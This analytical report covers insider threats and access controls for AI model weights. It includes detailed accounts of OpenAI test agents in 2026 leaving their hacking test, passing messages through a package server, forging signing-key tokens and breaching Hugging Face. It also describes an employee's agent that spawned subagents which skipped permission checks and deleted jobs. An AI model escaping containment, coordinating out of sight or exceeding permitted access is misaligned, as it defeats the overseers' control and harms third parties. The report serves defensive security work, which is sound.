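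xAI also sued OpenAI. In that case it accused a second engineer of copying infrastructure code and a finance executive of taking data center plans, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI* recounts. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for good. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin considered questions about past projects a routine part of hiring, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports, and warned that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's earlier work. A developer that loses secrets this way therefore can't count on recovering its losses from the thief's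 next employer.

### Sabotage at ByteDance and a recorder at OpenAI

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training jobs. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said the intern had tampered with code but that its commercial models were unaffected. It also said online reports of 8,000 affected chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. Almost everything public about the case comes from ByteDance, so both the accusation and the modest estimate of the damage deserve some caution.

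The intern allegedly harmed the team's work, but ByteDance did not accuse them of taking a model. An intern on a research team needs to run code on the cluster, so some of the access was legitimate, though it is unclear whether the intern exceeded it. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent sabotage. The relevant controls are having a second person review shared code and using separate machine identities to stop one user's job from changing another's files.

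In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he had also used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

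The alleged target was a conversation, which sign-in and approval systems don't protect. Physical security worked, since OpenAI found the device and prosecutors have camera footage from the room. In DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, researchers argue that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls would help against the alleged searches if they also covered the AI tool, but they wouldn't stop a recorder. OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. It also said that its main code repository, whose openness had worried some employees, does not contain them.

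### Weights leaked by approved recipients

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded too many for the removals to have much effect.

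Meta deliberately gave the files to approved applicants, so its internal access controls did not apply. It relied on screening applicants and on a license that barred them from sharing the weights. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who was presumably an approved recipient or got the files from one.

A similar leak happened to Mistral, a French AI developer, in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, and people noticed that it behaved like one of Mistral's. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that may help a developer trace who leaked a model but can't undo the leak.

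Both leaks show that a contract gives little protection once somebody else has the files. Suppose 1,000 organizations receive a model's weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Careful vetting can lower the 0.5%, but the number of recipients matters just as much.

### What six discovered cases can show

Neither strong sign-in nor an approval requirement would have stopped Ding. If Google had required two-party authorization for each document, a sensible colleague would have approved most of his requests, because reading those documents was his job. He stole the contents afterwards, by moving them somewhere else. The same is true of Li, if xAI is right, and of whoever leaked the Mistral model.

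Six cases are enough to show that people with legitimate access at AI companies sometimes misuse it, and that a large, competent security team can miss the misuse for a long time. They are almost useless for estimating how often this happens, because nobody knows what share of insider thefts companies discover. Two known thefts suggest about four in total if companies discover half of them, but about 40 if they discover 5%.

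The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Google might never have searched Ding's history if he had not made another upload and pitched his company to investors in public. xAI had a commercial reason to publicize its accusations because it was also fighting a competitor. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to settle quietly, and a theft that a control prevents usually doesn't lead to a lawsuit. The public record therefore can't be used to compare the controls that worked with those that failed.

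None of the six cases involved an employee secretly copying a leading model's weights from inside the company, but this doesn't necessarily mean that weights are secure. It may be because weights are better protected than design documents, but it may also be because a thief needs far more computing power to use them or is harder to catch.

### Using a model without reading its files

The most direct remedy is to let people work with a model through a service that keeps the weights and returns only results, as the broker does in the engineer's example.

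| Task | What the user sends | What she receives | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's answers | Prompts | Text | She can train an imitation on the answers |
| Fine-tune it | Data and approved settings | The name of a new checkpoint, which stays in the store | Harmful data can alter the model's behavior |
| Study its internal activity | Prompts and a choice of layers | Charts and summary statistics | Large outputs can conceal weights |
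| Find a damaged layer | The names of two checkpoints | The location and size of any differences | Repeated queries can reveal exact values |

The last risk is easy to limit. If a comparison tool revealed one weight per query, a user making 1,000 queries a second would need about 32 years to read all the weights of a trillion-parameter model. If it returned a whole layer per query, the same user would need only 100 queries to read a model with 100 layers. The size of each answer therefore matters more than the number of people who can query the tool.

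Custom code causes the most trouble. A researcher who can run any code with access to the weights can copy them into a log, a chart or a supposed test result. The service can still let her run custom code if it runs the code in a protected environment and limits its output.

Legitimate research results can be large, however. If each of the model's 100 layers produces 30,000 two-byte numbers for every token, a 1,000-token document produces 6 GB of internal activity. Sending that out would take 80 minutes at 10 megabits per second, and a reviewer would struggle to tell it from weights. The researcher should analyze it inside the environment and export a chart or short table that someone can check.

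Meta would have prevented the LLaMA leak if it had offered researchers a hosted service instead of the weights. But it would also have given up much of what it wanted, since many of those researchers needed to modify the model freely or run it on their own machines. The case for a hosted service is much stronger for weights that a developer does not intend to release.

An interface can let people use a model without giving them its weights. This kind of control would have helped Google less, because engineers can't design software for a chip without reading about the chip, and they can retype or photograph what they read. A document viewer that blocks bulk downloads is still worth having, since it would slow someone like Ding and make copying 1,000 files more conspicuous.

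### Fewer copies, and access that ends in time

Defenses around the main checkpoint store don't cover the copies that teams keep elsewhere for experiments. A company should give each temporary copy an owner and an expiry date when someone creates it, and search for copies kept past that date.

When an employee leaves, the company has to disable her account, end her active sessions and revoke her tokens. It also has to replace any shared secrets she knew and move her running jobs to a new owner. If the company misses a machine account she created, she may be able to use it to get back in.

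But removing access on the day someone resigns would have come too late in both the Ding and Li cases. Ding had finished most of his copying almost eight months earlier, and xAI alleges that Li copied its files three days before he resigned. Companies often check a departing employee's recent downloads for this reason. A review of the 90 days before Ding's resignation would have found the December upload but missed the first 1,000 files. The review should therefore go back as far as the logs do for people with access to the most valuable material.

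Google had an earlier opportunity on December 8, when it questioned Ding about unauthorized uploads. The safest response would have been to suspend his access until someone had searched his full history. This is hard on innocent employees, who sometimes copy files carelessly, but a paid suspension of a few days does little lasting harm. A signed promise, which both Ding and Li gave, is a poor substitute.

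### The time a thief needs

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected environment in a given period. The time *t* needed to copy a file of size *S* over a connection with bandwidth *B* is:

*t* = *S* / *B*

A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. The table gives copying times for other sizes and speeds.

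| File | 10 gigabits per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (a trillion parameters at 16 bits each) | 27 minutes | 19 days | 185 days |
| 1 TB (the same model at 8 bits) | 13 minutes | 9 days | 93 days |
| 500 GB (the same model at 4 bits) | 7 minutes | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 35 GB (70 billion parameters at 4 bits) | 28 seconds | 8 hours | 3.2 days |

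Slowing a thief helps only if someone notices before the copy is complete. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time from intrusion to discovery was 14 days. With transfers capped at 10 megabits per second, an attacker who began copying a one-terabyte model on the first day would finish in about nine days, before discovery in more than half of those cases. For espionage the median was 122 days, and the company would have to lower the cap to about 0.76 megabits per second to make the copy take that long.

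That comparison slightly understates the value of egress limits, because a low cap also makes theft easier to detect. Suppose an environment normally sends out 2 megabits per second. A thief who uses all of a 10-megabit-per-second cap raises traffic fivefold, which a simple alarm should catch within minutes. If he adds only 0.2 megabits per second to stay within ordinary variation, the copying takes 463 days.

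The cap has to cover the whole environment. If it applies to each account separately, a thief with 20 accounts can send 200 megabits per second and finish in about 11 hours. Changes to the cap, like changes to the approval system, should need a second person's approval.

An egress limit is one of the few controls that applies equally to insiders and outsiders. The network equipment enforces it whether or not the user had permission to read the file, and even if a fake request has fooled the approver.

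### Anthropic's limits and the ways around them

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. They were among more than 100 security controls it introduced or strengthened for Claude Opus 4. Many of the others, such as two-party authorization, followed practices that security-conscious organizations already used. Anthropic considered the egress controls more specific to AI because they use the size of the weights to the defender's advantage.

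The security systems can block traffic that looks like an attempt to copy weights. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's other infrastructure. To set limits, its staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems, and Anthropic reports that this also improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks.

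Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the limits or any results from testing them. It is therefore evidence that a leading developer considers egress limits practical, but only weak evidence that they work. Anthropic also said it would keep improving these controls and its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

Compression is the most obvious way around such a cap. A thief can store each weight with fewer bits, which usually makes the model somewhat worse but still useful. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed copy, and people used it anyway. Going from 16 bits per weight to four cuts the copying time by three-quarters. A company that wants 30 days' warning for a trillion-parameter model should therefore set the cap at 1.5 megabits per second, rather than the 6.2 that would be enough if a thief had to copy the full two-terabyte file.

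Smaller models are harder to protect with a bandwidth cap. At 10 megabits per second, an attacker could copy out a compressed 70-billion-parameter model in a working day. As developers learn to get more capability from fewer parameters, the models worth stealing may become easier to copy, and a cap that was low enough for one model may be too high for its successor. The developer then has to lower the cap or rely more on other controls.

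Legitimate traffic also limits how low the cap can go. Suppose a popular model generates a million tokens a second across all its servers, at about four bytes per token. Its answers take up 32 megabits per second, enough to carry out a terabyte in about three days. The company therefore can't cap the whole service at 10 megabits per second, but it can cap each server. With 1,000 servers, each needs only 32 kilobits per second, and a thief who controlled one would need almost eight years to copy out a terabyte. A thief who controlled all of them could still finish in three days by replacing the answers with weights, but customers would soon complain about the missing answers.

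Sometimes the weights have to move, for example to a new data center. With transfers capped at 10 megabits per second, a two-terabyte release would take 19 days, so engineers need a faster route. That route becomes the best target for a thief. It should accept only destinations that two people have approved, because the cap on other routes makes little difference if one administrator can add a destination alone. The file should also stay encrypted with a key that only approved hardware at the destination can obtain.

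A network cap also does not stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Companies therefore need to keep weights off laptops, disable or guard the ports on servers that hold them, and prevent anyone from being alone with those machines.

Finally, a bandwidth cap does little to protect ideas. At half a megabyte per page, the 2,000 pages that Ding took would come to one gigabyte. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, copying them out would have taken 13 minutes, compared with nine days for a one-terabyte model.

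## Two intrusions at AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models and datasets, and spent several days collecting its credentials. The models had left the environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In October, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Neither intrusion is known to have exposed a leading model's weights, but both tested identity controls against attackers that work much faster than people.

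### A credential shared by many test runs

OpenAI ran its tests in containers without direct internet access. Agents fetched the software they needed from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential.

In May, agents began leaving files on the server with requests for other agents, and these grew into a message board. The shared credential let them write files as well as fetch them, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw. On June 26, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym exploited a flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They then created two administrator accounts of their own.

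Giving each run its own credential would probably not have prevented this, since the flaw seems to have worked with any valid credential. It would have made the response easier, because staff could have revoked one run's access without affecting the others. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6 and rebuilt the server. On July 8, agents reached the internet again through other weaknesses in Artifactory.

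The agents were insiders at OpenAI, in the sense that Pistillo and colleagues propose, because they misused access the company had given them. At Hugging Face, they were outsiders with stolen credentials.

### From exposed tokens to several clusters

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to their test. Their first credentials there were users' tokens that were already exposed in public. The table shows how their access grew, with times from OpenAI's report.

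| Time (UTC) | What the agents obtained |
|---|---|
| July 10, 09:41 | 14 user tokens with write access, found in a public dataset |
| July 11, 04:38 | Credentials from the settings of a worker, a server that processes uploaded datasets |
| July 11, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a worker |
| July 11, 20:18 | A key to Hugging Face's VPN, its private network for staff |
| July 12, around midnight | A credential for the tool that manages access to clusters |
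| July 12, 16:18 | Database credentials, a private key for code repositories and dozens of outside API keys |
| July 13, 00:50 | Private source code |

The agents gained administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours after running their first command on one worker. The most damaging permission let a worker's service account read the credential for the cluster access tool. The agents used that credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. A worker that opens files uploaded by strangers is among the machines an attacker is most likely to take over, so it should have no credentials or permissions that give access to other clusters.

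Hugging Face had issued the 14 user tokens, so it could have revoked them if it had found them first. But the agents searched for tokens and posted their discoveries to the message board, making them available to every other agent.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions that investigators reconstructed for each day. Of about 17,600 in total, 7,677 took place on July 11, or one every 11 seconds. At that pace, intruders can take about 320 actions before a one-hour token expires. Short-lived tokens are therefore less protective against groups of agents than against a person typing commands. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's own conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

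Hugging Face had restricted network access to its code repositories, but the agents got around this by using the stolen VPN key to enroll an outside machine in the private network. Tying VPN access to a key that can't leave a company machine's security chip would have made this much harder.

The second failure involved code review. The agents changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge new code. Someone closed the request without merging it, but the repository's automated tests had already run the agents' code. Requiring a second person to approve each merge doesn't protect credentials available to tests that run before approval.

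### Limits that held, at least for a while

One agent, using the GPT-5.6 Sol model, obtained the temporary credentials of a single Hugging Face machine. The credentials let it read information about that machine and the pod the agent was using. It was denied access when it tried to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets.

This is direct evidence that narrow permissions can stop a capable attacker from using a particular credential more widely. The narrow permissions did not contain the intrusion, because other agents had found a broader credential on a similar worker. How well least privilege protects a machine depends on the most powerful credential an intruder can reach, so narrowing nine credentials out of ten may achieve little.

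Something similar happened at OpenAI. On July 9, agents got the rebuilt package server to issue them access tokens valid for a year without signing in. They later tried to turn these into administrator tokens and failed. They became administrators again only on July 13, when they found a different flaw. The limit on their access held for about four days, but nobody used that time to stop them.

It is less clear what protected Hugging Face's main database. The agents took production database credentials and mapped the addresses of the database cluster. OpenAI reports that they received limited results from a database used by the dataset workers. Network restrictions would be a good explanation for why working credentials did not lead to a larger loss, but OpenAI does not say whether such restrictions kept the agents out of the main database.

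Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and said the company had verified that its published software was clean. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if investigators establish that no unauthorized package was published, the intruders may still have had the access to publish one.

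### Alerts that did not lead to a halt

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27, the day after agents first became administrators of the package server, because a machine was probing others across the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

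The decision is understandable because ExploitGym is designed to make models carry out attacks, so an alert about an attack looked like the test working as intended. This is harder than the usual false-alarm problem in insider detection, because the responders correctly identified the source of the activity but still misjudged its importance.

The agents kept their administrator access for nine days, until heavy use made the server unavailable and a second alert followed on July 5. This time responders found the unauthorized accounts, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But the incident response managers did not realize how significant the message board was. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

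Stopping the run on June 27 might only have delayed the intrusion, since OpenAI resumed testing even after the much clearer evidence of July 5. OpenAI needed a rule that testing could not resume until someone could explain how the agents had obtained their access and show that they couldn't do it again.

The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, concerned unusual identity-related calls by accounts connected with Artifactory. Within about two hours and 40 minutes, agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets manager. They also took control of a server and created another administrator account before responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The alert was accurate and led to the discovery of the whole incident, but the response was too slow to protect the secrets.

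Those secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. There is no indication that agents used them to disable the monitoring. An AI developer should keep such credentials in a separate store, under different administrators, so that an intruder who steals everything in the main secrets manager can't also disable the monitoring.

OpenAI has since set its monitors of models' written reasoning and actions to page staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but testing a detector on an incident the company has already studied tends to give a flattering result.

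Hugging Face detected its intrusion by using language models to sort security alerts and connect related ones. Automated triage has performed unevenly in experiments but succeeded here, although the agents had already spent a weekend moving through the clusters. The company then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that at least one alert had not reached a responder promptly.

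Hugging Face's audit trail was more clearly useful. The company ran language models over more than 17,000 recorded events to identify which credentials the intruders had touched. This took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. Safety filters on commercial AI services had blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

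### Why revoking tokens was not enough

On July 13, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign its access tokens. As in the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, anyone who held the key could forge tokens that the server would accept.

Suppose responders find two forged tokens, numbered 17 and 18, and add both numbers to a list of revoked tokens. The server will now refuse those two, but the thief can use the stolen key to sign token 19, which is not on the list, and immediately regain administrator access. The table compares other responses.

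| Response | What it stops | What a thief with the signing key can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the forged tokens | Those tokens | Sign new ones |
| Delete the accounts the thief created | Those accounts | Sign an administrator token and create more accounts |
| Issue tokens for one hour instead of one year | Long use of tokens stolen from other people | Sign a new token whenever one expires |
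| Rebuild the server with the same key | Malicious software on the old server | Sign tokens that the new server accepts |
| Replace the key and stop accepting the old one | Every token signed with the old key | Nothing with that key |

The last response also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the old key, so all users and jobs need new ones. That disruption makes it tempting to begin with the other four responses. The company must also create the new key somewhere the thief can't read, and then delete any accounts or keys the thief made while the old key worked.

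A stolen signing key can remain dangerous long after the theft. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model in a separate test found the signing key in the package server's cache, along with the material to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left all this in a part of the cache that anyone on the network could read without signing in. The new agents forged an administrator token, and the server accepted it. They did not need to keep malicious software running on the server because they could make new credentials at any time.

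OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft, so nobody had a reason to replace the key urgently. Scheduled rotation would have helped only if it had been frequent. About six days passed between the theft and the reuse. If the theft came at a random point in the key's life, rotation every 30 days would have had a 20% chance of replacing the key in that time, and rotation every 90 days about a 7% chance. Daily rotation would have made the key useless by then.

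A better defense is to keep the signing key in a separate service that signs tokens but never releases the key. Agents who controlled the package server could still have requested forged tokens while they had access, but they could not have left a working key for others to find.

Hugging Face had the same weakness. On July 12, an agent forged a token with signing material from the company's production systems and used it to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Resetting the user's password or revoking their own tokens would not have prevented this, since the agent used neither.

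### Cleaning up credentials and checkpoints

Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the intruders had touched, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their tokens. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside account, and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. The match helped the two companies realize they were investigating the same intrusion.

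At OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They later removed Artifactory from that research environment, which also made its stolen signing key useless there. The 956 secrets are a larger problem because all of them must be treated as stolen. OpenAI does not report how many it replaced or how long this took.

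OpenAI also restricted access to the models themselves. By July 23, it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved and had locked their weights. Staff took six more days, until July 29, to find an overlooked checkpoint from the family that was still running with little traffic, even though this was an emergency and executives were receiving regular updates.

The company then moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying the checkpoints, which means encrypting them under a new key so that the old one no longer opens them. Rekeying protects the stored checkpoints from anyone who obtained the old key during the intrusion, but not any copy already decrypted. OpenAI does not report that anyone copied these weights. Locking them was also meant to stop its own staff and automated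 jobs from running the models.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. In October 2026, Cathedral told Anthropic that its own AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) summarizes the Washington Post's report on the case.

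A fuller retelling from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that some of the messages discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had also accessed business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. It said they had not accessed customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

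Business software is an attractive route for intruders because it often has standing access to a company's data. A tool that transcribes meetings or manages sales has to read calendars, files or messages, usually with its own credential. An intruder who takes over the tool can use that access without passing any employee's sign-in check. For this reason, RAND's third security level bars third-party services from accessing weights, but few companies could run their sales or hiring without outside software.

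The losses could be more serious than "sales, HR and IT systems" suggests, because employees paste keys into chat during urgent repairs and a single message can contain a research insight. Nobody has reported that Cathedral found keys or research insights, but an AI developer should not assume that its chat service holds only routine office messages.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the startup reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the vendor confirmed a fix, and says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws. Anthropic responded faster than OpenAI did in June. However, if its monitoring flagged only some of the activity, it missed the rest or did not recognize it as hostile, and the agents had already reached salary records and messages. A company can still lose data despite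 cutting off access the same day if agents can get in within 12 hours.

Cathedral's draft report described a serious gap between new attack methods and the defenses around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some rules of the program that invites outsiders to look for flaws, and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum.

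The two accounts also describe the attackers' effort differently. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside tools. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours Cathedral reports covers only the time its agents needed to find the successful route. The failed attempts, which only Anthropic has described, would be modest evidence that Anthropic's own systems are well defended.

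Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said outside applications connected to company systems are a problem for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed its vendors better, 凤凰网 reports. His assessment seems the fairest reading of the public evidence. Cathedral showed that Anthropic's business data was exposed, but not that its model weights were.

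Cathedral also did not show that the weights were safe. If its agents limited the data they opened, as Cathedral says, they may never have tried to get from the business systems to the checkpoint stores. To learn whether the separation between the two holds, Anthropic would have to let testers start with the access Cathedral gained and try to reach the weights.

### Accounts from interested parties

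Each company has an interest in how the intrusions are described. OpenAI benefits if the intrusion looks like a rare accident involving a research model it never intended to release. Hugging Face benefits if the attacker looks exceptionally capable, because that makes its weaknesses easier to excuse. Cathedral, which had raised $160 million by October, sells protection against the kind of attack it carried out. Anthropic has to reassure its customers.

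The evidence on the July intrusion is nevertheless much better. According to the news site breached.company, four separate accounts had appeared by August 26: one each from OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog, and one from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which worked on site without payment. The accounts agree on the forensic facts. The agents also left traces outside either company's control. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* examines more than 500 files the agents placed in public repositories.

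Public accounts of the October case rely largely on one newspaper article, which was based on a draft of Cathedral's report and statements from Anthropic. Several outlets repeat the same facts without adding independent confirmation. Cathedral has not named the software it exploited, so outsiders can't tell whether a narrower credential for that software would have prevented the loss or whether the flaw would have exposed the same data anyway.

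Both cases provide better evidence about controls that failed than about controls that worked. The theft of one signing key is enough to show that agents can find and reuse such a key, but one refused request is too little evidence to estimate how often narrow permissions stop an attack. Agents also try many routes at once, so a control may have held only because they found an easier route first.

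The July intrusion barely tested some controls. The agents used tokens and service credentials, and OpenAI does not describe them having to pass an employee's hardware-key check or get a second person to approve a request. The intrusion is therefore not evidence against either measure, but both protect only the routes on which a company requires them.

Egress limits were also unlikely to help, because the agents were targeting small files. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, the 731-megabyte download would have taken less than ten minutes, while copying a two-terabyte checkpoint would have taken about 19 days.

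## What AI developers promise, what laws require and who checks

The July and October intrusions let outsiders see how some access controls worked in practice. Outsiders usually know only what an AI company publishes, sometimes because a law requires it, and what the few reviewers it admits are allowed to report.

### Anthropic's security standard of May 2025

The most detailed early account is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic adopted ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

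This concern determined which attackers the standard covers. Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten very well-resourced non-state groups, because Anthropic expects the model to add little to the harm they can already do. That argument is reasonable for weapons, but it is a poor reason to ignore a state that wants the weights for hacking or to catch up in AI.

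Under the standard, an employee who needs the weights follows much the same steps as the engineer in the earlier example: using a security key, giving a reason, getting a second person's approval and receiving permission that expires. Company devices run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, though Claude helps to review routine ones. Partners that host the models must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks; it had expected to need 5–10%.

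These descriptions don't include test results. Anthropic wrote that outside audits of an early design had produced important suggestions, and that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An outsider can't tell whether those exceptions affect two old servers or half the research cluster.

### From required controls to risk reports

Anthropic has since changed its promises. Earlier versions of its safety policy listed the controls that each level required, and the company's February *Risk Report* (2026) calls those lists "overly rigid". In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and a risk report every three to six months. It also promises to keep its practices in line with each report or disclose noteworthy changes. Anthropic can therefore drop a particular control without breaking the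 policy if it discloses the change and overall protection stays as strong.

Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's fourth level, but it does not commit to reaching that level alone. It argues that if one developer paused to build defenses while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

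That argument is more convincing for pausing development than for controlling access, because a company can require a second approver whatever its rivals do, and doing so protects its own investment. But the public gains less from one company's security if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company could always revise its policy, but concedes that readers could easily get the impression of a binding promise.

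The February report lists ten controls on access to weights, several of which go beyond the 2025 account. Users of privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, and cloud rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved networks, even if the credential is valid. Like device-bound tokens, this check stops a thief who copies a token to his own machine, but not one who works through an infected laptop.

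*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's next risk report, notes that the company again lists ten controls but has redacted caveats on six without identifying which. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet protect weights against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. It expects the task to get harder as it takes on computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Its efforts to stop people from training imitations on its models' answers also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

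The August report is most informative about failures. For 11 months from May 2025, about 50,000 people working for human-feedback vendors used models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what the filters would have flagged. In another case, an employee's AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it because it had no monitoring record of those agents.

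As far as anyone has reported, neither failure exposed weights. But the missing filters were among the protections Anthropic announced in May 2025, so a company can report a safeguard in good faith while part of it is switched off. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the company's openness on the assumption that it is not silently leaving out the worst. Readers of the public version cannot test that assumption.

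### Who counts as an insider

On May 14, 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, regardless of their skill. A new engineer with no hacking ability therefore qualifies if she is allowed to request access. Anthropic does not promise that its standard will stop people who can get approval to reach the weights, although the approval rule still makes theft harder for them.

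This line is hard to maintain in practice. A criminal group that takes over the new engineer's account is within scope, but the engineer herself is not. The group's requests would look identical to hers, so Anthropic can't be highly protected against the group without controls that would also hinder her.

A second dispute concerns people who work for other companies. In November 2025, when Anthropic announced that its models would also run in Microsoft's data centers, a critic argued that it was probably violating its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run on machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights must be on those machines. A competent team with physical access and an executive's support could probably extract the weights while a machine was using them. The critic concluded that unless the cloud providers' staff count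 as Anthropic's insiders, the promise covers this attack and Anthropic can't keep it.

Two Anthropic employees gave different replies. A senior security manager wrote that ASL-3 protections extend to every cloud environment, but that he could not discuss particular partners. The other employee replied that the footnote put this attack out of scope, because "insider" can reasonably include people at partner companies who have authorized access. He thought it unlikely that thousands of partner staff had such access. He did not know why the footnote refers to access to systems that process weights instead of authorized access to the weights, and said he would push for clearer wording.

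The critic estimated that the broad reading of "insider" excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Under the narrow reading, a data center manager with no right to see the weights is not an insider, so Anthropic has promised to stop him.

The critic and another participant disagreed about whether he could technically succeed. The other participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can reach customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such protections, and that Anthropic itself has proposed hardware measures that most data centers lack. RAND's 2024 finding that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attack supports the critic, though it is now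 dated.

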